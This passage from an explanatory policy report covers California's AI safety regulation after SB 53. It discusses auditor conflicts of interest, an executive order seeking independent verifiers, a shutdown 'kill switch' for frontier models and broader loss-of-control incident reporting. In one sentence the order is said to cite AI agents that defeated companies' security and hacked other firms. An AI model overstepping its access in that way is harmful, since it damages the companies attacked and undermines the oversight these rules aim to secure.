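The laws still prepare for the kind of required audits that lawmakers removed from SB 53. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, described the remaining problems. Auditors often work for the companies they assess, which creates conflicts of interest, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to test easily. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators.

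On 18 September Newsom went further. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that organisations seeking approval under SB 813 must meet, and gave officials until 1 December 2027 to finish setting up the auditor registry. It also asked for advice on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside the labs of large frontier developers;
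- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control.

The kill switch revived part of SB 1047, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The advice, which came two months later, called for state safety standards, mandatory independent checks, a power to shut models down and broader incident reporting, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

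This supports the prediction that more regulation would follow, but not the idea that disclosure under SB 53 would cause it. The executive order instead cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, AI agents that had defeated companies' security and hacked other companies, and calls from within the industry for stricter rules. OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, and the attack might have led to new rules even without SB 53. The law did give lawmakers definitions and duties they could amend instead of writing a new law from scratch.

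Chilson's more specific forecast, that California would extend its rules to smaller companies, has not come true so far. The state has not lowered either of SB 53's thresholds, and the order proposed placing verifiers only at large frontier developers. LawAI has recommended that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That would widen the reporting duty for companies the law already covers without extending it to a startup that has never trained a frontier model.

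The proposed duties would also take time to become law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to work with the Legislature on any new bill. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would first bind developers in 2028 unless two-thirds of lawmakers agreed to treat it as urgent.
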